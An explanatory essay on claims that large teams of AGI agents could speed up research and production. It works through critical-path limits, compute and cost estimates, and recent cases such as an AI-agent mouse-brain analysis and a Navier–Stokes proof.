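# Speed-up of research and production from teams of AGI systems: the claimed gains and their limits

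## What is being claimed, and what do the words mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do. Several companies have said they intend to build one. Some of their leaders and some outside researchers expect that the owners of such a system would run thousands or millions of copies of it together, and so do research and production far faster than people can. The shortest version of the claim is that a team of AGI systems could do weeks of human work in minutes. The longer versions, which come with names and numbers, differ in what they describe: how fast one worker thinks, how many workers there are, how quickly science moves, or how much the economy produces.

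An AI agent is a running copy of an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a computer. A team of agents is many agents working on one project at the same time, with some way of dividing the work and combining the results. A million agents answering unrelated customers are not a team in this sense. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *What fully automated firms will look like* that a firm could copy whole teams as well as single agents. Once a team with a certain mix of skills had worked well, the firm could put copies of that team on a thousand projects at once.

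AGI has no settled definition. *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, collects several. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR's own working definition is AI that can do nearly all non-manual work as well as an expert, even on difficult projects that last months. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets the bar lower, at the median person on most cognitive tasks. The difference matters for any claim about speed, because copies of a median office worker would get through a lot of paperwork but might discover very little, whereas most of the forecasts below assume copies of an outstanding scientist. METR also records definitions based on economic results, such as world output growing 10% a year, but defining AGI this way assumes in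 advance that it brings rapid growth.

### The claim in its main versions

The best-known version of the claim comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who described a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He dislikes the term AGI and writes "powerful AI" instead. He defines it, both there and in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), as a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. Amodei, who once worked in biology, guesses that such systems could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in that field in 5 to 10 years. The 2026 essay imagines 50 million geniuses and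 is looser about speed. It describes AI systems as working "hundreds of times faster than humans", but has the imagined country take only ten cognitive actions for each human one.

In *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment firm, gave larger numbers for a narrower job, research on AI itself. He estimated that the chips available in 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, and that before long each would work at 100 times human speed, doing "a year's worth of work in a few days". He expected this to produce a decade of algorithmic progress (better methods that get more out of the same computing power) in a year or less. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), called the wider essay a useful synthesis of Silicon Valley thinking and warned that it relies on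 a great deal of speculation and projection. That seems fair. The headcount, for instance, rests partly on a rough assumption that people think at about 100 tokens (word fragments) a minute.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the broadest claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, using "technological progress" loosely to include scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances. To convey the pace, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925, so that people first walk on the moon in mid-1929. Their argument rests on growth rates. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of people. Once AI's share of research effort rivals the human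 share, the total starts to grow at roughly the AI rate. They acknowledge that this requires AI that can really substitute for researchers. They also expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than particle physics or drug development.

OpenAI has given a target date but no figure for the speed-up. In September, it wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also said it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers write more code and run more experiments, but it expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind those measures, a caution relevant to every version of the speed-up claim.

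Another version of the claim concerns price. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task will fall at least fourfold a year if present trends hold. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They call this prospect "Cognitive Industrialization". It involves getting much more AI work for the same money, and doesn't require AI more capable than today's. They acknowledge that newer models may need more computing power per task, which would reduce the saving.

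In these forecasts, the expected gain in discovery is far smaller than the expected gain in labour. Aschenbrenner multiplies research effort by about a million and predicts that progress will go ten times as fast. Amodei imagines millions of geniuses, each up to 100 times as fast as a person, and also predicts a speed-up of about ten, though he doubts that a century of biology could fit into one year. A century of progress in a decade is also a speed-up of ten, or somewhat more. So even the boldest forecasters assume that bottlenecks will greatly reduce the gain, and they disagree with the sceptics mostly about how much. The figure of ten is a judgement in each case. Amodei describes his predictions as guesses, and Aschenbrenner supports his mainly by saying that he finds a smaller gain hard to imagine.

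### Four gains in one office

An imaginary office that designs footbridges for towns helps to distinguish the quantities. The structural calculations for one bridge take an engineer 80 hours over two weeks, and the whole project takes 50 weeks from first sketch to opening day.

Suppose an agent does the same calculations at 100 times the engineer's pace and delivers them in 48 minutes. The speed-up of a piece of work is the time it took before divided by the time it takes now, so here it is 100. This speed-up comes from the agent's serial speed, which is how fast one agent works through steps that must follow one another, relative to a person. But the town's planners, the soil survey and the building crew take as long as before. The bridge opens after 48 weeks instead of 50, so the speed-up of the project is about 1.04.

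Suppose next that the office rents 100 agents that are no faster than its engineers. No single set of calculations is finished any sooner, but throughput, the total work all the agents finish in a given time, is 100 times that of one engineer. The office can now serve many more towns, or compare dozens of designs for each, if enough towns want bridges and people have time to look at the designs.

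Discovery, by contrast, means learning something nobody knew before. The office would make a discovery if it found, say, a joint that lets a bridge stand with half the steel. Many extra calculations might lead to such a joint, but most will be routine, and somebody has to find out which of the promising ones are right. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a small pilot that had trouble with this step. Twelve researchers in three teams had 100 minutes and several AI tools to produce an empirical paper. The tools generated material faster than the teams could evaluate it together, and researchers working in private sessions with an AI lost track of what their colleagues were doing. The pilot is a concrete case of throughput rising without a rise in discovery, but one short session with present-day assistants is weak evidence about AGI, which might do the evaluating as well.

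Economic output, finally, is the value of the finished goods and services, which in this example are usable bridges. If design makes up 5% of the cost of a bridge, agents that did it for free would make the bridge 5% cheaper, because steel, land and labour would cost the same as before. The simplest reason an enormous gain on one task may not bring a large gain in output is that the task may be a small part of the total time, the total cost, or both.

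Cheaper work can still raise output by more than its old share of the cost would suggest, because people buy more of it. OpenAI makes this case to business customers in *The work now within reach*: a firm can repair a process that used to need too much specialist time, or enter a market it could not serve at a profit. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells the agents, but the mechanism is sound. Towns that could never pay for a feasibility study for a bridge might now order one, and some of them would then build the bridge. The size of the gain depends on demand and on everything else a bridge needs.

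Aschenbrenner distinguishes research from the wider economy more carefully than many who quote him. He accepts the economists' model in which tasks that haven't been automated hold back the rest, but replies that his first claim covers only AI research, currently a small part of the economy. Other work, such as cutting hair, may well go on as usual in the meantime. He also forecasts economic growth of 30% a year or more, but this comes later in his argument and depends on additional steps, including working robots.

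### Ideas and loaves

Research and production respond differently to extra workers because they make different kinds of thing. A baker's second loaf is worth as much as the first, since a second family can eat it. But an engineer who works out the half-steel joint a second time adds almost nothing, because everyone could already use the first solution. Economists call ideas "non-rival" because one person's use leaves just as much for everybody else.

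Suppose each of n agents has an independent chance p of finding a particular idea. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in ten, ten agents succeed about 65% of the time, and 100 agents succeed almost always. Ten times as many agents therefore raise the chance of success by only about half, and most of the extra finds are repeats. In production, by contrast, ten times as many bakers with ten times the ovens and flour bake ten times as much bread. A well-run research team would reduce the repetition by sending its agents after different ideas, which helps as long as there are enough good directions to pursue.

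The same property makes research more powerful than production when it succeeds. A thousand bakers can feed only their own customers, whereas one better oven design can improve every bakery in the world. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes pursuing such gains by putting many replicas of an AGI system on one important problem at once, for example a discovery in energy that would lower prices for everyone. But somebody must then supply the concrete and build the power stations one by one.

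AI systems fall on both sides of this distinction. The owner of a trained model can copy it, like an idea, at almost no cost, but the chip capacity used to run one agent can't run another at the same time. Aschenbrenner starts with AI research partly because a better algorithm improves every copy running on the existing chips, without the need for a new factory.

### Who expects how much

Leaders of AI companies are prominent among those who expect very large effects. Amodei wrote in 2026 that powerful AI could be one to two years away. Researchers who study the long-term future, such as MacAskill and Moorhouse, expect decades of scientific development to happen within years or even months, and argue that governments should begin to prepare now. Some economists who model AGI also reach drastic conclusions. In Pascual Restrepo's long-run model, computers can do all the work that growth depends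 on, output grows as computing power expands, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more modest claim. They regard AI as a "normal technology", which Genewein and colleagues take to mean that its effects will be no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and will arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt. Some economists expect the tasks that AI cannot do to limit the pace of the rest, as happened after earlier waves of automation. Amodei himself says that many biologists have long doubted that better analysis can make up for a shortage of good experimental data.

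## How could weeks of human work be done in minutes?

Suppose the bridge office wants a comparison of possible designs that would take one engineer 160 hours, or four working weeks. A single agent working at 20 times the engineer's speed would need eight hours. A hundred agents no faster than the engineer would need about 17 hours, because some steps have to wait for others. To finish within an hour, the office would need a hundred agents that each work at 20 times the engineer's speed and are ready to start.

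### Where the speed comes from

An AI model produces its output one token, or roughly three quarters of an English word, at a time. An agent repeatedly generates tokens, calls a tool such as a calculation program, and takes in the result. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an estimate on the personal blog 01.me, puts the sustained output of leading agents in March 2026 at about 100 tokens a second, which is about 4,500 words a minute. A typical adult types perhaps 40 words a minute and reads about 240, so the agent writes over 100 times as fast as a person types and nearly 20 times as fast as a person reads. Agents take in text even faster than they write it, and Genewein and colleagues note that current models can read several books in seconds.

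These ratios are only a rough guide to serial speed. An agent may write out pages of reasoning where an expert would see the answer immediately, and people think faster than they type. The same agent would be 60 times as fast as a person if human thought runs at about 100 tokens a minute, as Aschenbrenner assumes. It has no speed advantage while it waits for a tool to finish. The factor of 20 used here is an assumption, towards the low end of Amodei's range of 10 to 100.

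Agents can also work at night and on weekends. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so an agent that never stops works 4.2 times as many hours. The extra hours matter most for long jobs, and only if the agent can keep going without help. According to 01.me, the most advanced coding agents in March could run alone for hours per session, up from a few minutes not long before.

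Copying also removes the delay of training each new worker. Training a structural engineer takes years, training a second one takes as long again, and no office could recruit a hundred of them for just the next hour. The owner of an AI system can copy the model along with its memory of past work. Genewein and colleagues describe how an operator could train a specialist on many lifetimes of simulated or recorded experience, start as many copies as the work requires, and stop them later without losing anything.

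A new colleague usually has to learn about the project. An exact copy of an agent that already knows the project can skip this, but today's teams of agents often don't use such copies. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis finds that an agent reuses more than 95% of its stored context (the text it has already processed) from one step to the next, but the helper agents it launches start with a fresh context. Each helper must read its instructions and files, which takes far less time than a person's first weeks in a job but uses computing power every time. Keeping a long context also has a drawback, because it takes up scarce memory on the chip.

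Agents could also share what they learn later. Copies of the same model could exchange records of their work or even the numerical updates that training produces. Genewein and colleagues caution that a record of someone else's actions may not be enough to learn how to make good decisions.

### Dividing one project

How much a large team speeds up a project depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. In the bridge comparison, agents can calculate dozens of designs in parallel. But the office must settle the requirements before the calculations start, and afterwards it must compare the results, choose a design and check the details, in that order.

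Let W be the total hours the project would take one person, C the hours that person would spend on the critical path, p the number of agents and s their serial speed. If no agent sits idle while a step is ready for it, then

time ≤ (W − C)/(p·s) + C/s

The formula comes from dividing the project into periods when all the agents are busy and periods when at least one has nothing to do. An agent has nothing to do only when every unstarted step is waiting for a step already under way. While any agent is idle, the team is therefore making progress on the longest remaining chain, so the idle periods total at most C/s hours. In C/s hours the team completes at least C hours' worth of human work, which leaves at most W − C for all p agents to share. Computer scientists use the same bound for dividing a program among processors, and call it Brent's theorem. The project also can't take less than C/s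 hours, however many agents join it.

The bridge comparison takes 160 hours of human work (W). Suppose 16 of those hours are on the critical path (C), and the office runs 100 agents, each working at 20 times human speed. The agents can share the other 144 hours of work, which takes them 144/2,000 of an hour, or about four minutes. The critical path takes 16/20 of an hour, or 48 minutes, so the total is about 52 minutes.

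| Who does the work | Critical path, in human hours | Longest time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 16 | 160 hours |
| One agent, 20 times as fast | 16 | 8 hours |
| 100 engineers | 16 | about 17 hours |
| 100 agents, 20 times as fast | 16 | about 52 minutes |
| 10,000 agents, 20 times as fast | 16 | about 48 minutes |
| 100 agents, 20 times as fast | 4 | about 17 minutes |
| 100 agents, 20 times as fast, plus a 24-hour wait | 16 | about 25 hours |

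Adding 9,900 agents saves only four minutes, whereas cutting the critical path from 16 hours to 4 saves 35 minutes. However many agents the office uses, it can't finish more than W/C times as fast as a single agent, which here is ten times. A manager can sometimes shorten the path by reorganising the work, for instance by starting detailed checks on five likely designs before anyone has chosen one. Four of those checks will be wasted, but that may be worth it if agents are cheap. Other chains of steps are inherent in the problem, because nobody can know the next step until the previous one has given a result.

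The 24-hour wait stands for anything that takes as long for an agent as for a person, such as a laboratory test or a client's decision. Neither p nor s reduces it. Even infinitely fast agents would cut only 52 minutes from a total of about 25 hours.

A fair comparison would also give the human side a team. A hundred engineers could split the project in the same way and finish in about 17 working hours, so the agents' only advantages over a human team of equal size are that each works 20 times faster and can work through the night. The reduction from four weeks to 52 minutes comes partly from comparing a hundred workers with one. It is still a real gain for an office that could never have assembled a hundred engineers.

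The formula holds W at 160 hours whatever the size of the team. In practice, agents duplicate each other's work and spend effort on coordination, so this assumption favors large teams.

### Fast agents or many agents

The team's combined speed is p·s, and an operator can reach the same combined speed with many slower agents or fewer faster ones. At a combined speed of 2,000, the bridge comparison takes 100 minutes with 200 agents at 10 times human speed, 52 minutes with 100 agents at 20 times, and 28 minutes with 50 agents at 40 times. If these options have the same price, the office should choose fewer, faster agents.

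Prices aren't equal, however, because of how chips run a model. To produce a token, they must read the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that make it up) from memory. One reading can serve many agents at once, so the operator can spread its cost across all of them. But each agent adds some work of its own, including reading its stored context, and this slows the others slightly. Suppose that one reading takes 5 milliseconds and that every agent adds 0.05 milliseconds. These numbers are invented, but they show the pattern:

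| Agents served together | Tokens a second for each agent | Tokens a second in total | Cost per token (100 agents = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 198 | about 50 |
| 10 | 182 | 1,818 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 18,182 | 0.55 |

An agent running alone on a machine is twice as fast as one of a hundred sharing it, but costs about fifty times as much per token. Going from a hundred agents to a thousand nearly halves the cost per token, but each agent runs at less than a fifth of the speed. Real systems follow this pattern less regularly. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has modelled the trade-off between speed and price. It identifies network delays between chips, model size and memory speed as limits on how fast a single agent can run.

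A single urgent project would probably do best with a few fast, expensive agents on the critical path and slow, cheap ones on everything else. A company with a million unrelated tasks and no hurry would use slow agents for nearly all of them.

### How many agents, and at what price

*Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates how many AGI systems could exist by dividing the available computing power by the amount one system needs. Both figures are uncertain. In *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham starts from 100 million human-equivalent systems, about one for each chip expected in 2030, counted in units of NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that the world would have 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The computing power one AGI would need is harder to estimate. If each needed ten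 H100s instead of one, Cunningham's population would fall to 10 million.

Li and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, avoid part of this problem by counting agents that run today's models. Production of AI chips currently depends on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. Li and Bye took projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many chips it could equip, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. They estimated that the chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models. Running nonstop, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. The estimate covers only hours, because the quality of the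 work varies. Delays in building data centres could also postpone some of the supply.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li estimated that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Capacity to run agents grew more because it depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, which are included in the index behind the estimate, described in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). An operator with a constant share of the world's chips, running the same model, could go from 100 agents to 460 in a year. The added agents would mostly increase throughput. The bridge comparison would finish only about three minutes sooner, but the office could run four or five such projects at once.

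A data centre's fixed power supply also limits how many agents it can run. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its previous-generation H200. The benchmark replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve while keeping each above a set speed. This is the best case, and NVIDIA sells both products, but even a much smaller improvement would let an operator run many more agents with the same power supply.

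Li and Bye don't give a price for an agent-hour, but they estimate that if a fifth of the projected computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Dividing this revenue by the corresponding agent-hours gives very roughly $10 to $90 per hour for a top-model agent. At a serial speed of 20, the work in the bridge comparison takes eight agent-hours and would cost $80 to $720 if the office pays only while agents are working. Reserving 10,000 agents for 48 minutes, or about 8,000 agent-hours, would cost $80,000 to $720,000 and save four minutes.

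Studies cited by Genewein and colleagues found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, or 13-fold by another estimate. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology did. But Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts a shortage of computing power for agents with long contexts, which would raise the price of the most capable models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. Both can be true, because the price of a given ability can fall while the price of the best models rises. The first AGI systems would presumably be among the best models, so teams of them could be expensive at first even if today's agents become almost free.

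### Could a collective outperform a large organisation?

Genewein and colleagues extend the reasoning from single projects to whole organisations. Their standard for artificial superintelligence is a system that outperforms, on virtually all tasks, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and does so perhaps ten times as fast. They think a large collective of AGI systems might meet this standard even if each member were only about as intelligent as a person.

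Genewein and colleagues begin with human organisations. A research institute can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, because people divide the work and specialise. AGI systems could do the same and might lose less to poor coordination. People exchange information slowly, so large organisations pass it up and down through layers of managers. Copies of one AI model could share a goal and communicate much faster, and an AGI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee. The agents might also organise themselves through a market, buying and selling services at prices that direct effort to where it is most useful. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of copies, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would fall short of superintelligence.

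In terms of hours alone, the standard is easy to meet. Twenty thousand experts working 2,000 hours a year for ten years put in 400 million hours. An agent with a serial speed of 20 that runs day and night does the equivalent of about 175,000 human hours in a year, so some 2,300 agents could match the experts' total in one year. Li and Bye expect enough hardware for at least ten thousand times that many. On that estimate labour would not be scarce, and the argument depends on whether the agents' hours would achieve as much as the experts' hours.

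That is much less certain, because the members of the collective would be median performers, while the standard involves experts. Genewein and colleagues partly answer this objection by pointing out that the first AGI would already be better than people at many tasks, as current models are. They also acknowledge that more computing power helps with some kinds of problem and hardly at all with others.

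Identical copies may also lack the diversity that helps human groups, and so gain only from working in parallel. In today's teams of agents, specialisation is often superficial, such as giving the same general model different instructions, and the gains often come from parallel work. Copies may also share the same gaps. For example, current models learn mainly from human concepts and might be poor at forming new ones from raw data. Genewein and colleagues suggest that greater numbers, speed and organisation could still take a collective far beyond human level, but this seems doubtful for problems that require a concept no copy can form.

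A collective could also make mistakes as a group if a false belief spreads from agent to agent or a few faulty members mislead the rest. The case for better coordination is weaker than the case for more hours because it rests mainly on analogies with firms and markets. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a collective's capability might grow in proportion to its size and speed, or faster, but they leave the relationship as an open question.

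## What have large teams of AI agents done so far?

OpenAI and two partners have come closest to doing weeks of work in minutes. In October 2026, they ran 1,946 agents on existing measurements of mouse brains, and after 32 minutes had leads to test in the laboratory. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI also released hundreds of other mathematical results in early October, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day. These achievements are substantial, but running times alone are little guide to how much human work the agents replaced.

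### Mouse-brain data in 32 minutes

OpenAI's partners were PerturbAI, a biotechnology company, and Scripps Research, a biomedical institute in California. The agents worked on an atlas of the mouse brain described in *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq* (Shi, Korshunova and colleagues, 2026). To build the atlas, scientists had disrupted 1,947 genes linked to disease and recorded how the activity of other genes changed in about 7.7 million cells. The cells came from 74 mice, according to *PerturbAI emerges from stealth with an atlas full of data* (Orelli, 2026). The scientists had finished all these experiments before the agents began, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (EconoTimes, 2026).

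Each agent analysed one part of the atlas, as Torres (2026) explains in *No. 032*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science. The agents examined cells' responses to the disrupted genes, searched the scientific literature and looked for mechanisms that could explain them. The system then combined their findings into a searchable map of genes, cell responses, earlier studies and possible mechanisms. One lead concerned Dctn1, a gene linked to a rare brain disease called Perry syndrome. Genes involved in making cholesterol were more active in cells where the scientists had disrupted Dctn1. The researchers suggest that the transport of cholesterol may play a part in neurodegeneration, but they need experiments to test this.

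Biologists compared 20 pairs of reports, each with one from the team and one from a single agent, without knowing which system had written which. They preferred the team's report in 45 of 60 judgments and the single agent's in 10, with 5 ties, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026). They considered novelty, supporting evidence and whether an idea deserved follow-up, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026). But they didn't test whether the explanations were true or compare the reports with one written by a human. In the largest workload, the team cited more than 700 sources and the single agent cited 11, so the biologists may have preferred the team's reports partly because they looked better supported.

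The 32 minutes covers only the analysis. 凤凰网 reports that PerturbAI took months to produce the atlas and that its collaboration with OpenAI had lasted about a year. The laboratory tests are still to come.

OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* presents the gain as "minutes instead of months". The researchers assumed a time for each gene and each paper, and estimated that one person would need several months to a year to go through the same results and literature. They didn't time anyone. The estimate is plausible, since a working year of 2,000 hours comes to about one hour per gene. Even if it is ten times too high, the agents did one to five weeks of human work in about half an hour (taking "several months" to mean at least three). For this kind of work, the shortest version of the speed-up claim therefore already seems true.

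Most of that speed-up came from the number of agents. Running 1,946 agents for 32 minutes takes about 1,040 agent-hours. People would have needed an estimated 500 to 2,000 hours, so each agent worked at roughly half to twice a person's pace. Some agents may have worked faster than this and then waited for the others to finish. Fifty biologists could have split 2,000 hours of this work and finished in about a week. More likely, they would have studied only the most striking genes, so the agents probably did some work that nobody would have paid people to do.

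### Ten thousand agents on one proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. Mathematicians had wanted to know since the 1930s whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth. The alternative is that it develops a "singularity", in which the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute named this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a prize of $1 million.

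OpenAI's agents proved that a singularity can occur in a fluid. In their solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inwards, shrinking and speeding up while its energy stays finite. The proof resolves the problem, because the official statement allows such a force.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the agents reached their result. On 1 September, staff set a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. They divided the agents into groups whose members could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send each other messages. Some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on an easier problem and showed that a singularity can occur in the Euler equations,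 which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity (internal friction).

The staff concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pass the most useful ideas from each group to the others. They also switched to a better version of the model partway through. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it finished 88 hours after the first agents had started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took a further 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

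People therefore made several decisions that a research director would make, such as when to abandon other problems and which ideas to share. Quanta Magazine describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. AGI systems might make these decisions themselves, but this run didn't test whether they could.

Although the run was short, the 10,000 agents would have worked 880,000 hours in total if all of them had run throughout, as much as 440 people working full time for a year. They wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, enough to fill roughly a million books. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price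 of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million. A mathematics department could employ many people for the same amount, but they might not find a proof.

The 88 hours also do not include earlier work by others. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had found a possible way to make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, then pursued it for about a year with help from Anthropic's models. In August they proved that a singularity can occur in the Euler equations with an outside force. Credit for the Navier–Stokes result is disputed because OpenAI began its run after hearing a rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of that work.

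Also, 88 hours is not a typical time for a problem this hard, because OpenAI launched its agents on all six open Millennium problems and announced a solution to one. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, since the staff moved many of them off the other five problems before they had had an equal chance to solve them. But a prediction of how a similar team would do on the next hard problem should still include those failures.

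### Hundreds of results and a sign error

On 6 October, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results from an internal model. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), a survey of young mathematicians conducted that autumn, puts the number in the hundreds. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, unless P equals NP, no efficient method can approximate many optimisation problems even slightly better than the standard methods do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof invents a completely new construction. This is some evidence that AI systems can do more than recombine existing human ideas.

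The release is harder to use as evidence about speed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) attributes the results to an internal model but doesn't give the number of agents or the running time. The model had existing mathematics to build on, and the release contains manuscripts, summaries of the model's reasoning and Lean versions of many of the proofs.

OpenAI began making corrections almost at once. On 7 October, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others the same day and made further fixes later in the month. Three withdrawals among hundreds of results is a low rate, but it includes only errors that somebody had found. When many results appear together and some depend on others, one error can affect several of them before readers have had time to check.

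A proof with a sign error in an essential step won't pass Lean's check. The withdrawn manuscripts therefore presumably had no complete Lean version, or had one that proved something slightly different from the text. Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to confirm that the statement means what the manuscript claims, and to read the results to learn which matter.

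AI systems could take over some of this checking, but how well they do it depends on the tools they have. Torres describes an experiment in which researchers planted one flaw in each of 200 papers from leading journals and asked four language models to review them. The best model caught about 60% of the flaws and the worst caught 17%. Agents seem to do better when they can run code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks and reviewed each other's work. Most of the experiments involved small language models, so an agent could test a claim by running the code. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected mistakes in their own work before publishing it. Maier concludes that the agents checked work reliably when they ran the code, but had few new ideas.

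### How long a task can a model complete?

Companies choose which successes to announce, so announcements are a poor guide to what a model can usually do. METR, an evaluation organisation, takes a more systematic approach. It estimates how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people need, at which the model succeeds in 50% of attempts.

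In November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. METR found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year. It also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

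A horizon of 27 hours describes the size of a task by how long it takes a person, not how long a model can work. One model might finish a 27-hour task in 40 minutes and another might take three days, and both could have the same horizon. So the doubling every 3.6 months means that agents are completing tasks that take people longer, not that agents are getting faster at that rate.

A long horizon doesn't make a model reliable either, because at that length half the attempts fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a model runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of a task. Its chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is then

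0.5^(t/27)

The model would have to stick to tasks of about four hours to succeed nine times in ten, and about 23 minutes to succeed 99 times in 100. Real failures are less regular, since a model may always fail at some short tasks and always succeed at some long ones. But a manager who needs dependable work should plan around tasks much shorter than the headline figure.

A team can make up for unreliable members if their answers are easy to check. If each of ten independent attempts has a 50% chance of success, at least one will succeed 99.9% of the time, and a checker can pick it out. Without a checker, the manager has no good way to choose among the ten answers. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so ten of their attempts may be worth far fewer than ten independent ones.

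### Did the tasks suit large teams?

| | Mouse-brain analysis | Navier–Stokes run | October mathematics release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear goal? | Partly: find explanations worth testing | Yes: prove one of four official statements | Yes, for well-known conjectures |
| Material already there? | Yes, after months of experiments | Yes, published mathematics | Yes, published mathematics |
| Cheap to check? | No, leads need experiments | Yes, 17 hours for the Lean version and its verification | Yes with a complete Lean version, slower without |
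| Human comparison? | An estimate for one person | None for the same problem | None |

None of the teams had to wait for anything like the soil survey in the bridge project. The mouse-brain agents already had their measurements, and the mathematical agents needed only computers and existing theory. In much other research, scientists have to collect new data before they know what to do next.

The mouse-brain work also split into pieces that agents could analyse at the same time, so its longest chain of dependent steps took no more than 32 minutes. In the Navier–Stokes run, agents needed earlier results to make progress on later ones, and the run took 165 times as long as the mouse-brain work with five times as many agents. The tasks are too different for that ratio to mean much in itself, but it would be a mistake to treat 32 minutes as the general pace of research by agents.

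Being able to check results easily may matter even more than having the data. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where researchers can verify candidate solutions at negligible cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A team of agents working on mathematics can fail thousands of times if a computer recognises the attempt that works, but when a team produces thousands of biological leads, somebody else has to find out which are true. The Navier–Stokes run therefore ended in a discovery, while the mouse-brain study has so far produced leads that still need testing.

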